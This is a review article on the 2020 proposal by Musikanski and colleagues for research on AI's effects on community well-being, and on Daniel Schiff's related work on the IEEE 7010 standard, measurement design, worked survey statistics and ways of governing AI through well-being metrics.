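# AI and community well-being: the 2020 research proposal by Laura Musikanski and colleagues, and Daniel Schiff's related work

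## What did the proposal ask for, and who wrote it?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Community Well-being* (2020), Musikanski, Rakova and colleagues proposed a new field of research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects communities, meaning both places such as towns and groups of people with a shared interest. They argued that these effects were largely unknown and that researchers lacked the tools to identify them. They published the article in the *International Journal of Community Well-Being* for readers who study quality of life and may know little about AI. They pointed to only two earlier reports that came close to the subject: a 2016 Stanford University study of AI's possible effects on cities, and *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 2019 volume on AI ethics from the engineering body IEEE.

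The journal labels the piece a perspective article. It contains no original data and reports no systematic search of the literature, so "largely unknown" is the authors' informed judgment of the field as it stood in 2019.

### The authors, and the link with Daniel Schiff

Five people wrote the proposal. Laura Musikanski directs the Happiness Alliance, a Seattle organization that promotes measuring happiness and well-being. James Bradbury also listed the Happiness Alliance as his affiliation. Bogdana Rakova worked on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture. Rhonda Phillips, of Purdue University, had edited books on community development and community well-being, from which the proposal takes several definitions. Margaret Manson was an independent researcher.

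Neither Daniel Schiff, a scholar of AI policy, nor John Havens, of IEEE's initiative on AI ethics, wrote the proposal, though readers sometimes credit it to them. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) does not list it among his journal articles.

The mistake is easy to make, because both men worked with the proposal's authors on related papers. *A New Paradigm for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Development* (Schiff, Murahwi and colleagues, 2019), written with Musikanski and Havens, makes a short case for measuring well-being while building AI. A year later Schiff, Musikanski and Havens joined Aladdin Ayesh to introduce an IEEE standard on the subject. Their paper, *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), cites the proposal to support its remark that the measurement of AI's effects is still at an early stage. Schiff also wrote a paper with Rakova, another of the proposal's authors.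 *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) examines why companies so seldom put their ethical principles into practice, and uses the same IEEE standard as its example of a remedy.

### What counts as a community, and as its well-being

The proposal defines community to include both communities of place, meaning neighborhoods and towns, and communities of interest, such as the people who share a chat room, a national professional association or a labor union. For well-being, the authors follow the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes well-being statistics for its member countries. The term covers people's current living conditions and quality of life, plus the natural, economic, human and social resources that will sustain them over time. By this definition, an AI system that raised a town's income while using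 up its water would both help and harm the town's well-being.

Community well-being means the economic, social, environmental and other conditions that affect how well people in a community live. Musikanski and colleagues divide it into eleven domains: work; health; education; culture; community; government; the environment; time balance; psychological well-being; subjective well-being and affect (people's own sense of their lives and their feelings); and the economy and standard of living, which takes in housing, food, transport and communication technology. The list is similar to the OECD's Better Life Index and Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index. Musikanski and colleagues also found it consistent with a review of the indicators that 47 communities in the United Kingdom used.

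One of the scheme's eleven domains of community well-being is itself "community", and the article does not explain how psychological well-being differs from subjective well-being. A larger omission is the relation between individual and community well-being. The authors accept that each influences the other but put the relation outside their scope, so a reader cannot tell from the article whether a community could be doing well while many of its members were doing badly.

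Online groups count as communities because the definition depends on what connects people, and a shared interest is enough. The authors also point out that online communities already use AI heavily, for chatbots, matchmaking, analytics and content management. The resulting changes may have gone unnoticed because the technology is everywhere and nobody had metrics for it. The authors expect the effects to differ between groups, so AI may affect gamers very differently from people on a dating site or the residents of a town. That is a sensible reason not to study towns alone, but the list of domains suits towns better than online groups. Housing, local government and the natural environment mostly don't apply to a gaming group, and the article offers no shorter list for online groups.

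### Threats and benefits

The threats come mostly from other people's work. Four are from the ethicists Josh Cowls and Luciano Floridi: AI may devalue human skills, erode people's self-determination, reduce their control and remove their responsibility. The authors add bias, loss of privacy, disputes over who owns and governs data, manipulation, unemployment and economic inequality. They also cite the psychologist Jean Twenge, who linked phones and other information technologies to poor sleep, isolation and depression.

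Twenge's evidence is about screens rather than AI specifically, and much of the evidence for benefits has the same limitation. Musikanski and her colleagues cite findings that information technology can widen access to public services, education and health care, help reduce unemployment and keep people safe in disasters. They consider these findings relevant because phones and computers now usually contain some AI, which is true but doesn't show how much of the effect came from AI. An experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, in which autonomous software agents improved coordination among groups of people, is more relevant. Musikanski and her colleagues also list uses of AI in medicine, finance, traffic management, primary schools, nursing homes and crime prevention, but acknowledge that the effect of all these on community well-being is largely unknown.

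Musikanski and colleagues argue in full for only one threat, which comes from who builds AI. For-profit corporations do a growing share of AI research, and they do it to increase profit. The largest, among which the authors count Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, are publicly traded. The authors say most publicly traded companies treat short-term profit as their foremost responsibility, in keeping with the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 doctrine that the only social duty of business is to increase profit, so long as it competes openly and without fraud. Community well-being therefore does not enter into most of these companies' decisions. Communities that lack money, expertise and organization fare worst because they have no way to take part in developing AI.

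This is a plausible account of companies' incentives, but as an account of what companies do, it relies on Friedman's doctrine and offers no study of corporate decisions. Schiff and colleagues, again including Rakova, took a milder view a few months later, describing firms' motives as a mixture of real ethical concern, economic logic and public relations. Even on Friedman's terms, a company would have to attend to a community's well-being wherever the law required it or customers insisted on it, and the proposal's remedies partly depend on that.

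The proposal's example of AI going wrong in a particular place is Sidewalk Labs, the Google sister company that planned a technology-heavy district in Toronto. In a single sentence, Musikanski and her colleagues cite two analyses of the project and conclude that AI in the hands of governments or public-private partnerships can erode trust, disrupt social life and create problems with privacy and data handling. The case complicates the argument about profit, because a public authority was a partner in the project and residents still had doubts.

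Both lists date from 2019, as does the article's account of AI. Musikanski and her colleagues divide AI into narrow systems, which each solve one kind of problem; general AI, which could solve many kinds; and a self-aware "super AI". They wrote that only narrow AI existed. Their example was Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could not have searched for a venue for a community event. That account is out of date, since a single language model can now discuss a chess position, find the venue, write the invitation and translate it. The article also cites a 2018 survey in which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at writing a bestselling book by 2049. The first of those dates proved too cautious. These changes don't weaken the case for the field, and the authors themselves wrote that the arrival of general AI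 would make the work "all the more pressing". But more general systems make the work harder, because a narrow system has a fairly definite set of users and purposes, while a general one may affect all eleven domains at once.

### Communities taking part in building AI

The proposed field has three components. The first is developing indicators, which are quantities that researchers measure repeatedly to track AI's effects on each domain of a community's well-being. Communities would help choose the indicators.

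The second would give communities a part in building the AI itself. The authors start from community development, a field that aims both to strengthen a group's ability to act collectively and to bring about improvements through that action. By that standard, a useful AI system that arrived ready-made would be half a success, since the community would have gained a tool but no new capacity to make decisions. They suggest using action research, in which researchers and community partners study the local situation together, design a response, see what it does and revise it, in repeated rounds. In AI development, each round would also show the community how development choices affect people's lives, in time for it to object.

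The authors borrow an idea from engineering to keep communities involved once a system is running. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person supervises an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) gives the example of a credit-scoring program that turns down an adult because someone mistyped the applicant's age. A person who sees the applicant's photograph can catch the error. The public can also hold the supervisor accountable. Rahwan argues that this works when everyone agrees on the goal, as passengers and crew agree that their plane should land safely.

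Human-in-the-loop oversight fails when the goal itself is in dispute. Software that steers millions of driverless cars must balance the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians, and an expert overseeing it has no special authority to choose that balance. Rahwan proposes putting society in the loop, which he summarizes as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. People affected by the system would first have to settle tradeoffs between values such as security and privacy, and then decide who may benefit and who must bear the burdens. Engineers would need those decisions in a form they can program, and the public would need measurements that show whether the system complies. Rahwan compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would end road deaths but also end driving, so regulators look for a balance that people will accept and adjust it as they learn.

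Musikanski and colleagues describe this as the whole society supervising AI. Rahwan's version is less literal, since citizens stay out of the details but judge the results and can replace the people in charge. Musikanski and colleagues go on to ask for an investigation of "community-in-the-loop" systems, but they do not define them. Presumably, a particular community would settle the trade-offs for the AI that affects it. Rahwan's channels for settling trade-offs are votes, opinion polls, civic institutions and the press. A town has most of these, a labor union has some, and the users of a dating site have hardly any. Musikanski and colleagues also do not say what should happen when two communities share one system and want different things from it.

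Others have used the phrase since. *Community-in-the-loop* (2022) approaches it from business ethics and criticizes writers on AI ethics for neglecting both the business setting and deep conflicts over values. A more practical version comes from Austin, Texas, where Meme Styles runs a research and activism organization called Measure. In an interview, *Bringing Communities into the Loop*, Styles and Rangel-Pacheco (2026) discuss the problem with relying on a single human in the loop, who brings their own biases, decides for everyone and may never have been near the harm. Measure held a meeting of about 150 people in Austin, taught them about AI, showed them which AI systems the city was deploying and asked what responsible AI should mean to them. More than 200 people came to a second meeting. Styles reports that participants wanted a say before officials pass a policy. She describes the aim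 as shared authority, though the interview includes no example of a city system that changed as a result.

### AI built for community well-being

The third component is AI whose purpose is to protect or improve community well-being. The authors have in mind both threats that AI creates and older problems that have little to do with AI, such as climate change, water scarcity, unaffordable housing, discrimination, mental illness and distrust of institutions. Their examples, which they call "imagined and real", include robots that clean up toxic waste, software that makes energy grids more efficient, tools that involve residents in a city's budgeting, and crowdsourced planning for disasters.

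This part of the proposal draws most heavily on "AI for social good", a movement that grew out of a series of interdisciplinary workshops and that companies such as Microsoft and Google have joined. The proposal cites *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager and colleagues, 2019), the report of a 2016 workshop in Washington. The report covers work on cities, sustainability, health and public welfare. On transport, Hager and colleagues reason that better-managed traffic makes journeys shorter and more predictable, which relieves a known source of stress. They add that driverless cars may pollute less because they brake and accelerate less, and that a city is livelier, socially and economically, when people can move about easily.

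Musikanski and colleagues ask researchers and industry to learn from this movement and adapt it. The main change would be in how success is judged. A traffic project would have to show gains in time balance, health or environment for the people of a particular place, and it would also have to count losses in other domains. Privacy could be one of those losses. Hager and colleagues credit the coming transformation of transport partly to instruments that can measure what was previously unmeasurable, but a street full of instruments also creates the kind of privacy problem that critics raised in Toronto. The third component therefore depends on the other two, because somebody has to measure the losses and somebody other than the developer has to decide whether they are worth it.

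Musikanski and her colleagues doubted that any one discipline could manage all this. They wanted community organizers, companies, policy makers and academics to build the field together and to treat communities as systems in which a small change in the right place can have large effects. They adapted a list of such places from the systems theorist Donella Meadows. They suggested that the subject may be a "wicked problem", the planners' term for a problem so tangled and changeable that work on it never finishes.

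### The standard IEEE 7010

Musikanski and colleagues found few existing efforts to measure AI's effects on well-being. One was an IEEE project that Musikanski was then chairing, which became IEEE 7010, a method for organizations to assess how their AI systems affect human well-being. IEEE (2020) approved it in March 2020, published it that May and still lists it as active. Compliance is voluntary. IEEE classes it as a recommended practice, which is stricter than a guide but less strict than a full standard. Schiff and colleagues describe its five activities: an organization analyzes its system and consults users and other affected people; chooses a set of well-being indicators; collects data before people use the system and again over time; analyzes the data and improves the system; and then repeats the process. According to the Happiness Alliance, Musikanski chaired the working group from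 2018 to 2020 and Rakova took an active part. Purdue University's *Daniel Schiff* lists Schiff as its secretary, and IEEE's *Wellbeing Metrics Standard for Ethical Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, the form that first authorized the project, lists Havens as chair. "Community" is among the standard's domains, but Musikanski and colleagues noted while the project was still under way that, although it could be used to measure AI's effect on a community, it was not designed specifically for that.

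## How could AI's effect on a community be measured?

The proposal's first component is indicators for measuring AI's effects on community well-being. Musikanski and colleagues knew of no framework or tool developed for this purpose. Researchers had studied technology's effect on single areas such as inclusion, health and the environment, and a few organizations had started to assess its effect on well-being in general. Musikanski and colleagues wanted to build on those efforts and on the community indicators that many places already use to track what their residents value, but they proposed no specific indicators.

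Research has grown since then, but much of it is still theoretical. In *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being, found in searches up to the end of 2024. They classed 54% as conceptual, 28% as quantitative and 18% as qualitative. Few of the studies asked how people felt about their own lives, and few involved the affected people in the research, which Musikanski and colleagues had wanted.

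### The OECD's indicators and the existing surveys

One starting point was the OECD's *How's Life in the Digital Age?* (2019), which compiles 33 indicators of how digital technology affects people's lives. Twenty track opportunities, such as online courses and job searches, and the other thirteen track risks, such as cyberbullying, exposure to disinformation and jobs that machines could take over.

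These indicators fall well short of measuring AI's effect on a town. They describe countries, and they cover digital technology as a whole, often using computers or the internet to represent it. They also concentrate on individuals, as the OECD explains in its methods chapter, *Understanding how the digital transformation affects people's well-being*. The OECD calls them proxies. For example, it uses the number of people who make medical appointments online to represent a range of changes in health care, but that number could double without anyone becoming healthier.

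The proposal makes the list sound more closely related to community well-being than it is. It quotes the OECD as describing "an imperfect set of indicators related to community well-being", but the sentence in the OECD's executive summary says the indicators "do not adequately cover all life dimensions and OECD countries" and doesn't mention communities.

The other starting point was the sources of IEEE 7010's indicators, which include the European Social Survey, the World Values Survey, the OECD's Better Life Index, the United Kingdom's measures of national well-being and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Their main advantage is that researchers have already tested the questions, so a town that asks them can compare its answers with the national ones.

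National figures will rarely reveal a local effect. Suppose average life satisfaction fell by one point, on a scale from 0 to 10, in a town of 50,000 people in a country of 50 million. The national average would fall by 0.001 points. A national survey of a few thousand people might include two or three residents of the town, or none.

### Does IEEE 7010 already fill the gap?

In their 2020 proposal, Musikanski and colleagues wrote that the IEEE 7010 standard was "not specifically designed" for communities. But later that year, after IEEE had published the standard, Musikanski (2020) wrote in *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* that it "provides a method for measuring the impact of AI on community well-being".

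The first answer fits the standard better, because each IEEE 7010 assessment covers one product or service and the people it may affect. The standard does mention communities in its definition of well-being, and it lets an organization adapt an indicator when the national version doesn't suit a smaller group. But in their account of the standard, Schiff and colleagues, who include Musikanski, describe no way to sample a whole town, weigh one neighborhood's losses against another's gains, or add up the effects of several AI systems.

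Neither paper includes a case from a real community. Musikanski's review is three pages long and asserts the point without an example. Schiff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there were no case studies of IEEE 7010 yet, and their own examples, a driverless car and a healthcare robot, are hypothetical. A town could borrow the standard's many indicators and its sensible order of work, but someone would still have to design the part that makes it a measure of a community.

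### Choosing indicators with residents

Measuring AI's effect on a community starts with deciding what to measure, and residents can name things that a standard list leaves out. Michalski, Ragunathan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a community-driven definition of community wellbeing*, held video focus groups with 15 adults from Toronto, Peel, Greater Sudbury and Thunder Bay in Ontario. They showed participants a collage of community life and asked what was missing. Participants talked about access to services, having a say in regional decisions, and being noticed. For example, after one commuter missed the usual trip to work, a fellow regular asked the next day if everything was okay.

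None of the OECD's 33 indicators would register the loss of encounters like that one. The OECD counts the spread of telework as an opportunity because it saves people time, but fewer commuters would also mean fewer such encounters. It is reasonable to value either the time or the encounters more, and only the people who live in a place can say which matters more to them.

The study's fifteen participants are too few to represent four municipalities, and almost all of them had lived in their community for at least five years. The study was not about AI either. It is better evidence that residents raise different subjects than it is of what a final list should contain. A town that writes all its own questions also cannot compare its results with those of other places, and the later steps depend on comparison. A reasonable compromise is a short set of standard questions, also used in the comparison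 town, plus a few chosen by residents.

### One headline indicator or a dashboard of many

Most governments that measure well-being publish a dashboard, which shows many indicators side by side without combining them. Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026), in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, argue that a dashboard needs a headline figure, and that it should be people's satisfaction with their lives as a whole. Without it, they say, officials can pick whichever indicators support their case, and nobody can tell whether life has improved when some indicators rise and others fall. Dashboards also tend to mix the conditions for a good life, such as income, with outcomes, such as life satisfaction. When residents rate their satisfaction, they decide for themselves how much each condition counts. Burger and colleagues give the example of household spending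 that rises because food has become more expensive. The increase can look like a higher standard of living, but people who are struggling to pay will report the strain.

Another argument for naming one main indicator in advance is statistical. If AI had no effect on a town and researchers tested 33 unrelated indicators at the usual 5% significance level, they would have about an 82% chance of finding at least one false effect. That effect could as easily be a benefit found by a company as a harm reported by an honest researcher.

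The case against relying on life satisfaction alone is also strong, and Burger and colleagues accept much of it. People adapt to bad conditions and may stop reporting them. Life satisfaction changes slowly, and so many things influence it that linking a change to any one policy is hard. It can rise while a minority does badly or the environment deteriorates. The proposal's definition of well-being also includes the resources that will sustain people in future, which no question about present satisfaction can cover.

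The choice between two subjective indicators can change the result. Iacus and Porro (2025), in *Two Americas of Well-Being*, used a language model to estimate life satisfaction and happiness in US counties from 2.6 billion tweets posted between 2014 and 2022. Estimated life satisfaction was higher in rural counties, while estimated happiness was higher in urban ones. Happiness also fell sharply in 2020–2022, while life satisfaction changed much less. Tweets could provide local estimates where surveys have too few respondents, but they only represent people who post, and people don't always post what they would tell an interviewer.

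Burger and colleagues recommend life satisfaction as the headline measure, with other indicators beneath it. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, are more concerned about what a single total would hide. Their framework covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, for communities as well as individuals. It compares what an AI system adds to these with what would have happened without the system, and with the resources and risks involved. It also includes safeguards to stop a gain in one dimension from cancelling an unacceptable loss in another. Ruan and colleagues have not tested the framework in the field or calibrated its weights.

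A town trying to detect AI's effect needs to measure both specific conditions and life satisfaction. Specific conditions, such as unemployment or waiting times at a clinic, respond sooner than life satisfaction does and have fewer possible causes. Life satisfaction helps to show whether the change mattered to people. Before collecting any data, the town should say which indicator it will use to decide whether AI had an effect.

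### Taking a baseline and finding a comparison

IEEE 7010 calls for baseline data collected before people start using a system. Schiff and colleagues recommend collecting these data both from the people the system will affect and from a statistically similar population, which helps to show what would have happened without the system.

A baseline is easy to set when a city switches on a new system on a known date, but much harder for a chatbot that residents adopted one by one over three years. Researchers would at least need to know how much AI each place uses, and that information has only recently begun to appear. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced the first nationally consistent estimates of AI use for US counties, based on anonymized Microsoft data about major AI services. Because many counties have small samples, their model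 also uses data from neighboring counties. This makes each estimate steadier, but it may hide real differences between neighbors, which are often the most natural places to compare. The estimates also cover only where people use AI, not how it affects them.

Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, draw on the methods that governments use to evaluate policies. The best option is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI system. Where that is impossible, researchers can compare two similar regions, only one of which has the system. They warn that the regions may differ in other ways, that effects may spill over from one to the other, and that the system may affect different groups differently.

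An average can hide uneven effects within a community. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found no significant change in total employment in the US occupations most exposed to AI, but the makeup of the workforce in them did change. A town that tracked only its total number of jobs would miss such a change. It would need to break its results down by age, income, occupation and neighborhood, which requires a bigger survey because each group has to be large enough to measure.

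A more basic problem with online communities is knowing who belongs to them. A town has a census, so researchers know roughly how many people live there and can check whether their sample resembles the population. A gaming group or dating site has a list of accounts, which the company that runs the platform usually controls. One person may hold several accounts, many accounts are inactive, and some may be bots. A labor union is easier to study because its members are known. Unhappy members of an online community can also leave, so average satisfaction among those who remain may rise because the system drove the others away. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the original members, including those who quit.

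Platforms can run experiments more cheaply than towns can. Havrda and Rakova suggest giving a new recommendation system to one group of users and not to another. But in a close community the two groups talk to each other, so it may be better to assign whole groups than individual members.

### A worked example

Suppose a town introduces an AI system, and researchers survey life satisfaction there and in a similar town without it, once before the system arrives and once after.

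| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with the AI system | 6.8 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| Comparison town | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

The researchers subtract the comparison town's change from the first town's change, a method known as difference-in-differences. The estimate is −0.2 − 0.0 = −0.2. This assumes that satisfaction in both towns would have changed by the same amount without the AI system.

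Suppose each survey reaches 400 people, chosen independently each time, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 2. Each of the four averages then has a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1. The estimate combines all four, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, as large as the estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.2, so the researchers cannot tell the result from zero.

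They also can't conclude that the system is harmless. If it did lower satisfaction by 0.2, a study of this size would reach statistical significance only about 17% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, researchers need a standard error of about 0.2/2.8, or 0.071, which takes about 3,100 respondents per town per survey, or some 12,500 interviews altogether. Interviewing the same people both times would halve the number of respondents needed if people's two answers had a correlation of 0.5.

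It is reasonable to look for an effect as small as 0.2 points. In a 2026 survey of employed US adults, reported in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, life satisfaction was about 0.1 standard deviations higher for each increase of one standard deviation in the number of tasks for which people used AI. On the scale in this example, that would be 0.2 points, though in the opposite direction. A fall of 0.2 points in a town's average could also be serious for some residents, because the average would fall by that much if one resident in ten lost two points and nobody else changed.

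A larger sample doesn't rule out other causes. If a factory in the first town closed between the two surveys, surveying 3,100 people would measure the combined effect of the closure and the AI system more precisely. The researchers could check whether satisfaction fell among people with no connection to the factory. With several earlier surveys, they could also check whether it had been falling before the system arrived. The better solution is to study more towns, because a factory is unlikely to have closed in every town that adopted the system.

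### Studies that compare many places

*Artificial Intelligence as a Service, Economic Growth, and Well-Being* (Makridis and Mishra, 2022), an early attempt on that scale, compared 343 US cities. Cities where AI job postings grew faster also had faster economic growth. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), the researchers matched the postings with a Gallup poll that surveyed 1,000 people a day about their physical, social, career, community and financial well-being. Growth in AI jobs was associated with higher well-being, especially physical, social and financial. This is a correlation, and AI companies may prefer to hire in cities where conditions are already improving. Job postings also measure where people build or operate AI, which may be far from the places it affects.

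Results vary with how studies measure exposure to AI. Luna Carmeno and colleagues describe a 2024 study of 137 countries that linked AI adoption to lower current and expected life satisfaction. Among individual workers, the US survey found a small positive association, while *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, with data on more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, reports a weak negative one. This may partly be because the US survey counted the tasks for which people used AI, while the European measure included software that allocates work and tracks employees. A community indicator that combined using AI tools with being supervised by them could show no effect even if the two had opposite effects.

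The closest thing to a causal study of the effects of AI's physical presence is *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), which estimates that doubling a US state's data center capacity lowers residential electricity prices by 3.5%, for a given level of residential demand. The study also tested for effects on neighboring states, since power lines cross borders, and found signs that prices take time to fall. The result runs against the common complaint that data centers raise electricity bills, which is a good reason to measure such effects. But it is a state-level average and covers only one indicator. Residents of a town next to a data center may care more about their water supply. Only 1% of the well-being studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed looked at how AI's infrastructure and supply chain affect people.

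### When many AI systems act together

With all of these designs, it is hard to show that a particular AI system caused a change (the problem of attribution). The OECD gives three reasons this is hard for digital technology. People adopt it gradually, so there is no clear "before" and no obvious picture of life without it. Different groups adopt it at different rates. It also spreads at the same time as other large economic and social changes. The OECD's example is research by Twenge and colleagues on smartphones and teenage depression. The two rose together, but the OECD saw no strong evidence that one caused the other.

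AI is harder still to assess because residents of a community rarely encounter only one system. The same people may apply for jobs through screening software, get their news from a recommendation system and ask a chatbot for advice. If ten systems each lowered a town's life satisfaction by 0.05 points, and the effects added up, the total would be half a point, which is a large fall. But to detect any one system's effect with the design above, researchers would need about 50,000 respondents per town per survey, more than many towns have residents. Ten companies could therefore each assess their own product properly and detect no effect. The effects may also interact, since one system can make another's worse or cancel it out.

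IEEE 7010 assesses one product at a time, so it would miss this. A community would first have to measure the total effect by tracking overall AI use and well-being across many places, then look for the systems most likely to be responsible. Havrda and Rakova doubt that a single company could do this monitoring, and suggest that governments or nonprofits help build shared systems for it. They list how to divide the effects among individual AI systems as a problem for future work.

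Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that linking changes in well-being to a particular AI product is difficult in theory and in practice, but they argue that this is a reason to refine impact assessment rather than abandon it. They are right where refinement is possible. A city that plans to introduce a system everywhere could start with a few randomly chosen neighborhoods and compare them with the rest, which would reveal far more than a survey afterwards. A general chatbot that everyone already uses leaves no such comparison group. Surveys can still show that a community is doing worse, and residents can say what they think is responsible, but neither will show how much of the decline the chatbot caused.

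## How could well-being measures help to govern AI?

A survey showing that a town is doing worse leads to change only if a legislature, a public buyer or a company acts on the result. Musikanski and colleagues used the list they adapted from Donella Meadows to suggest where such action could come from. It ranks nine "leverage points" for changing a system by expected effect, from 9 (weakest) to 1 (strongest).

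| Rank | What to change | The proposal's example, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Parameters | Fund community-based AI; write a standard for AI development |
| 8 | Buffers | Lower the barriers that keep the public out of AI development |
| 7 | Physical structure | Rearrange university buildings so that disciplines mix |
| 6 | Feedback loops | Make sure that gains from AI reduce inequality |
| 5 | Access to information | Give people and communities control over their data |
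| 4 | Rules | Require an account of AI's effects, and correction of harm |
| 3 | Structure of the system | Let communities develop, monitor and adjust AI together |
| 2 | Metrics, goals and values | Guide AI by well-being instead of profit and growth |
| 1 | Mindset | Question what people accept as normal |

A standard such as IEEE 7010 comes under point 9, the weakest, although Musikanski was chairing the group that wrote it. The order follows Meadows's general theory of systems, and the proposal offers no evidence that it holds for AI. The order also ignores feasibility, because a parliament can pass a law but cannot enact a new mindset.

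The laws in point 4 would create two duties: to account for AI's effects on community well-being, and to adjust a system that harms it. The proposal covers them in one sentence and doesn't specify who would report, who would check, or how much proof of harm would trigger a correction. The standard of proof matters most. A single system's effect is so hard to prove that a law requiring firm proof would rarely lead to a correction, but a law that blamed AI for every fall in well-being would penalize companies for falls with other causes, such as factory closures. A workable rule would probably lie in between. For example, it could require a company to investigate and open its data to independent researchers when an indicator named in advance falls.

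Under point 5, individuals and communities would learn how others use their data, and could decide when that use starts and stops. Community control goes further than individual consent, because data about most members of a union or a neighborhood reveals much about the rest. Community control would also make online communities easier to study. But the proposal does not specify who would decide for the community, or how to protect a minority that wants to keep its data private.

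Point 2 is the most ambitious of the three. Musikanski and colleagues expect that guiding AI by well-being metrics would shift people's values from wealth, status and appearance toward community and relationships. But values could easily shape metrics instead, since companies measure profit because their owners want it. IEEE has since given milder advice. According to *IEEE Publishes Paper* (2023), a notice from the American standards body ANSI, IEEE advised companies to expand their performance indicators beyond finance to cover human well-being and ecological sustainability. Managers would still have to decide which to put first when profit and well-being conflict. Havrda and Rakova also warn that metrics encourage gaming, and executives would be more tempted to do it if their pay depended on the metrics.

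### Schiff's advice to companies and governments

Schiff's papers say more about how an organization would use the measurements. In their 2019 workshop paper, Schiff and colleagues set out six principles:

- Define well-being broadly, to include areas such as health, work, education and community.
- Consult people whom the AI system affects indirectly, as well as its users.
- Choose scientifically valid indicators, but interpret them in light of the product and its setting.
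- Collect data repeatedly, starting from a baseline.
- Learn from the results, improve the product, and report inside and outside the organization.
- Keep repeating the process, because products and their effects change.

External reporting matters most for governing AI, because regulators and residents can only act on results they have seen. The paper also recommends making well-being a key measure of an AI system's success, which applies the proposal's point 2 to a single product.

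In the 2020 paper on IEEE 7010, Schiff and colleagues also recommend that governments write regulations and standards to protect well-being from AI's effects, and that they follow a process like IEEE 7010 whenever they develop or invest in AI. They say governments should also consider using the standard in grant-making and as a way for companies to show that they comply with regulations. Outside its formal recommendations, the paper notes that governments already sometimes take a company's use of industry standards into account when they award contracts, and that a 2016 US research plan discussed writing AI standards into requests for proposals.

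Purchasing is probably the most practical of these routes for a town. It needs no new law, and a contract can require baseline data, named indicators, published results and a right to cancel. But it only covers systems the town buys, not the chatbots and social media that residents choose for themselves. Using IEEE 7010 as proof of compliance is riskier, because the standard lets an organization select its own indicators. A regulator that accepted a completed assessment would be letting companies choose what to be judged on.

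### Why principles seldom change practice

By 2019, more than 20 companies had published principles or policies for responsible AI. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff and colleagues give five explanations for why such documents have so little effect. *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* published a later version of the paper in 2021.

- **AI's effects are complex.** Engineers tend to think about the physical harm that a single product might do, while AI can also affect relationships, politics, mental health and the environment.
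- **Responsibility is spread across many hands.** Engineers answer for the quality of the product and managers for revenue, while ethicists may advise without any power to decide.
- **Disciplines approach problems differently.** An engineer may pick one mathematical measure of fairness and stop there. A social scientist may call for changes to capitalism that no engineer can make.
- **There are too many tools.** One review that they cite found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI. Many come without practical instructions, and researchers have not tested enough of them to know which work best.
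- **Companies separate the relevant staff.** The people who consider a system's social effects often work apart from those who build it, so neither group learns enough from the other.

All five explanations concern knowledge and organization. None covers a company that understands the harm and profits from it, which was the proposal's main worry. Schiff and colleagues accept that some firms may publish principles mainly to protect their reputations. Better methods will not be enough if many firms do this.

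Schiff and colleagues' remedy is a framework that meets six criteria. It should be *broad* enough to cover many kinds of effect, and *operationalizable*, meaning that staff can turn its goals into specific actions with someone responsible for each. It should be *flexible* enough to suit different systems and settings, and *iterative*, so that organizations repeat it throughout a system's life. It should also be *guided*, with instructions that a moderately skilled user can follow and public evidence that it works, and *participatory*, with a role for the people the system may affect. They think impact assessments can meet these criteria, and they consider both IEEE 7010 and the Canadian government's algorithmic impact assessment promising.

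They illustrate the idea with forest restoration. A company sells software that uses images of land to find where new trees would absorb the most carbon. If it considers only carbon, it may recommend land that indigenous people use or that endangered species need. Opponents may then delay the planting, so that even the carbon target fails. With a well-being impact assessment, the company would proceed as follows:

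1. Staff list the people and things that the system may affect. They notice possible effects on species diversity, the local economy and native groups.
2. The company consults the local governments that buy its software, along with landowners, conservation groups, scientists, businesses and native people. It continues to consult them while the forest is under management.
3. These conversations lead to new indicators. The company had been tracking forest area as a share of all land. It might add the number of people who need treatment for neglected tropical diseases, economic losses from disasters, and the share of cities where civil society takes a direct part in planning.
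4. The company and its partners measure the new indicators as well as carbon and forest area.
5. Engineers build some of the new data into the software as targets or constraints. For matters that a model handles badly, such as species diversity, a board representing the affected groups reviews the recommended sites.

Schiff and colleagues describe the indicators and the company's actions in this example as hypothetical, and they knew of no restoration project that had assessed its AI in this way. The example has weaknesses that a trial would probably expose. The suggested indicator for disaster losses compares them with global economic output, and the one for participation counts cities, so neither could measure how one company's software affected one forest. The board can only offer feedback, and the example does not say what happens if native groups reject a site that the company still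 recommends.

### Shared testing

Havrda and Rakova's "enhanced" assessment extends IEEE 7010 by adding indicators for eight themes that recur in statements of AI principles, including privacy, fairness and human control. A company might measure how many users know what data it collects about them, or how easily they can opt out of an automated decision. Havrda and Rakova illustrate the assessment with an imaginary AI assistant that suggests games, books and online content to parents and young children. The company behind it wants to help disadvantaged families, but worries that the assistant could reduce the time parents spend with their children. It runs a pilot in one city and assesses it together with parents, kindergartens, local government, regulators and civil society groups.

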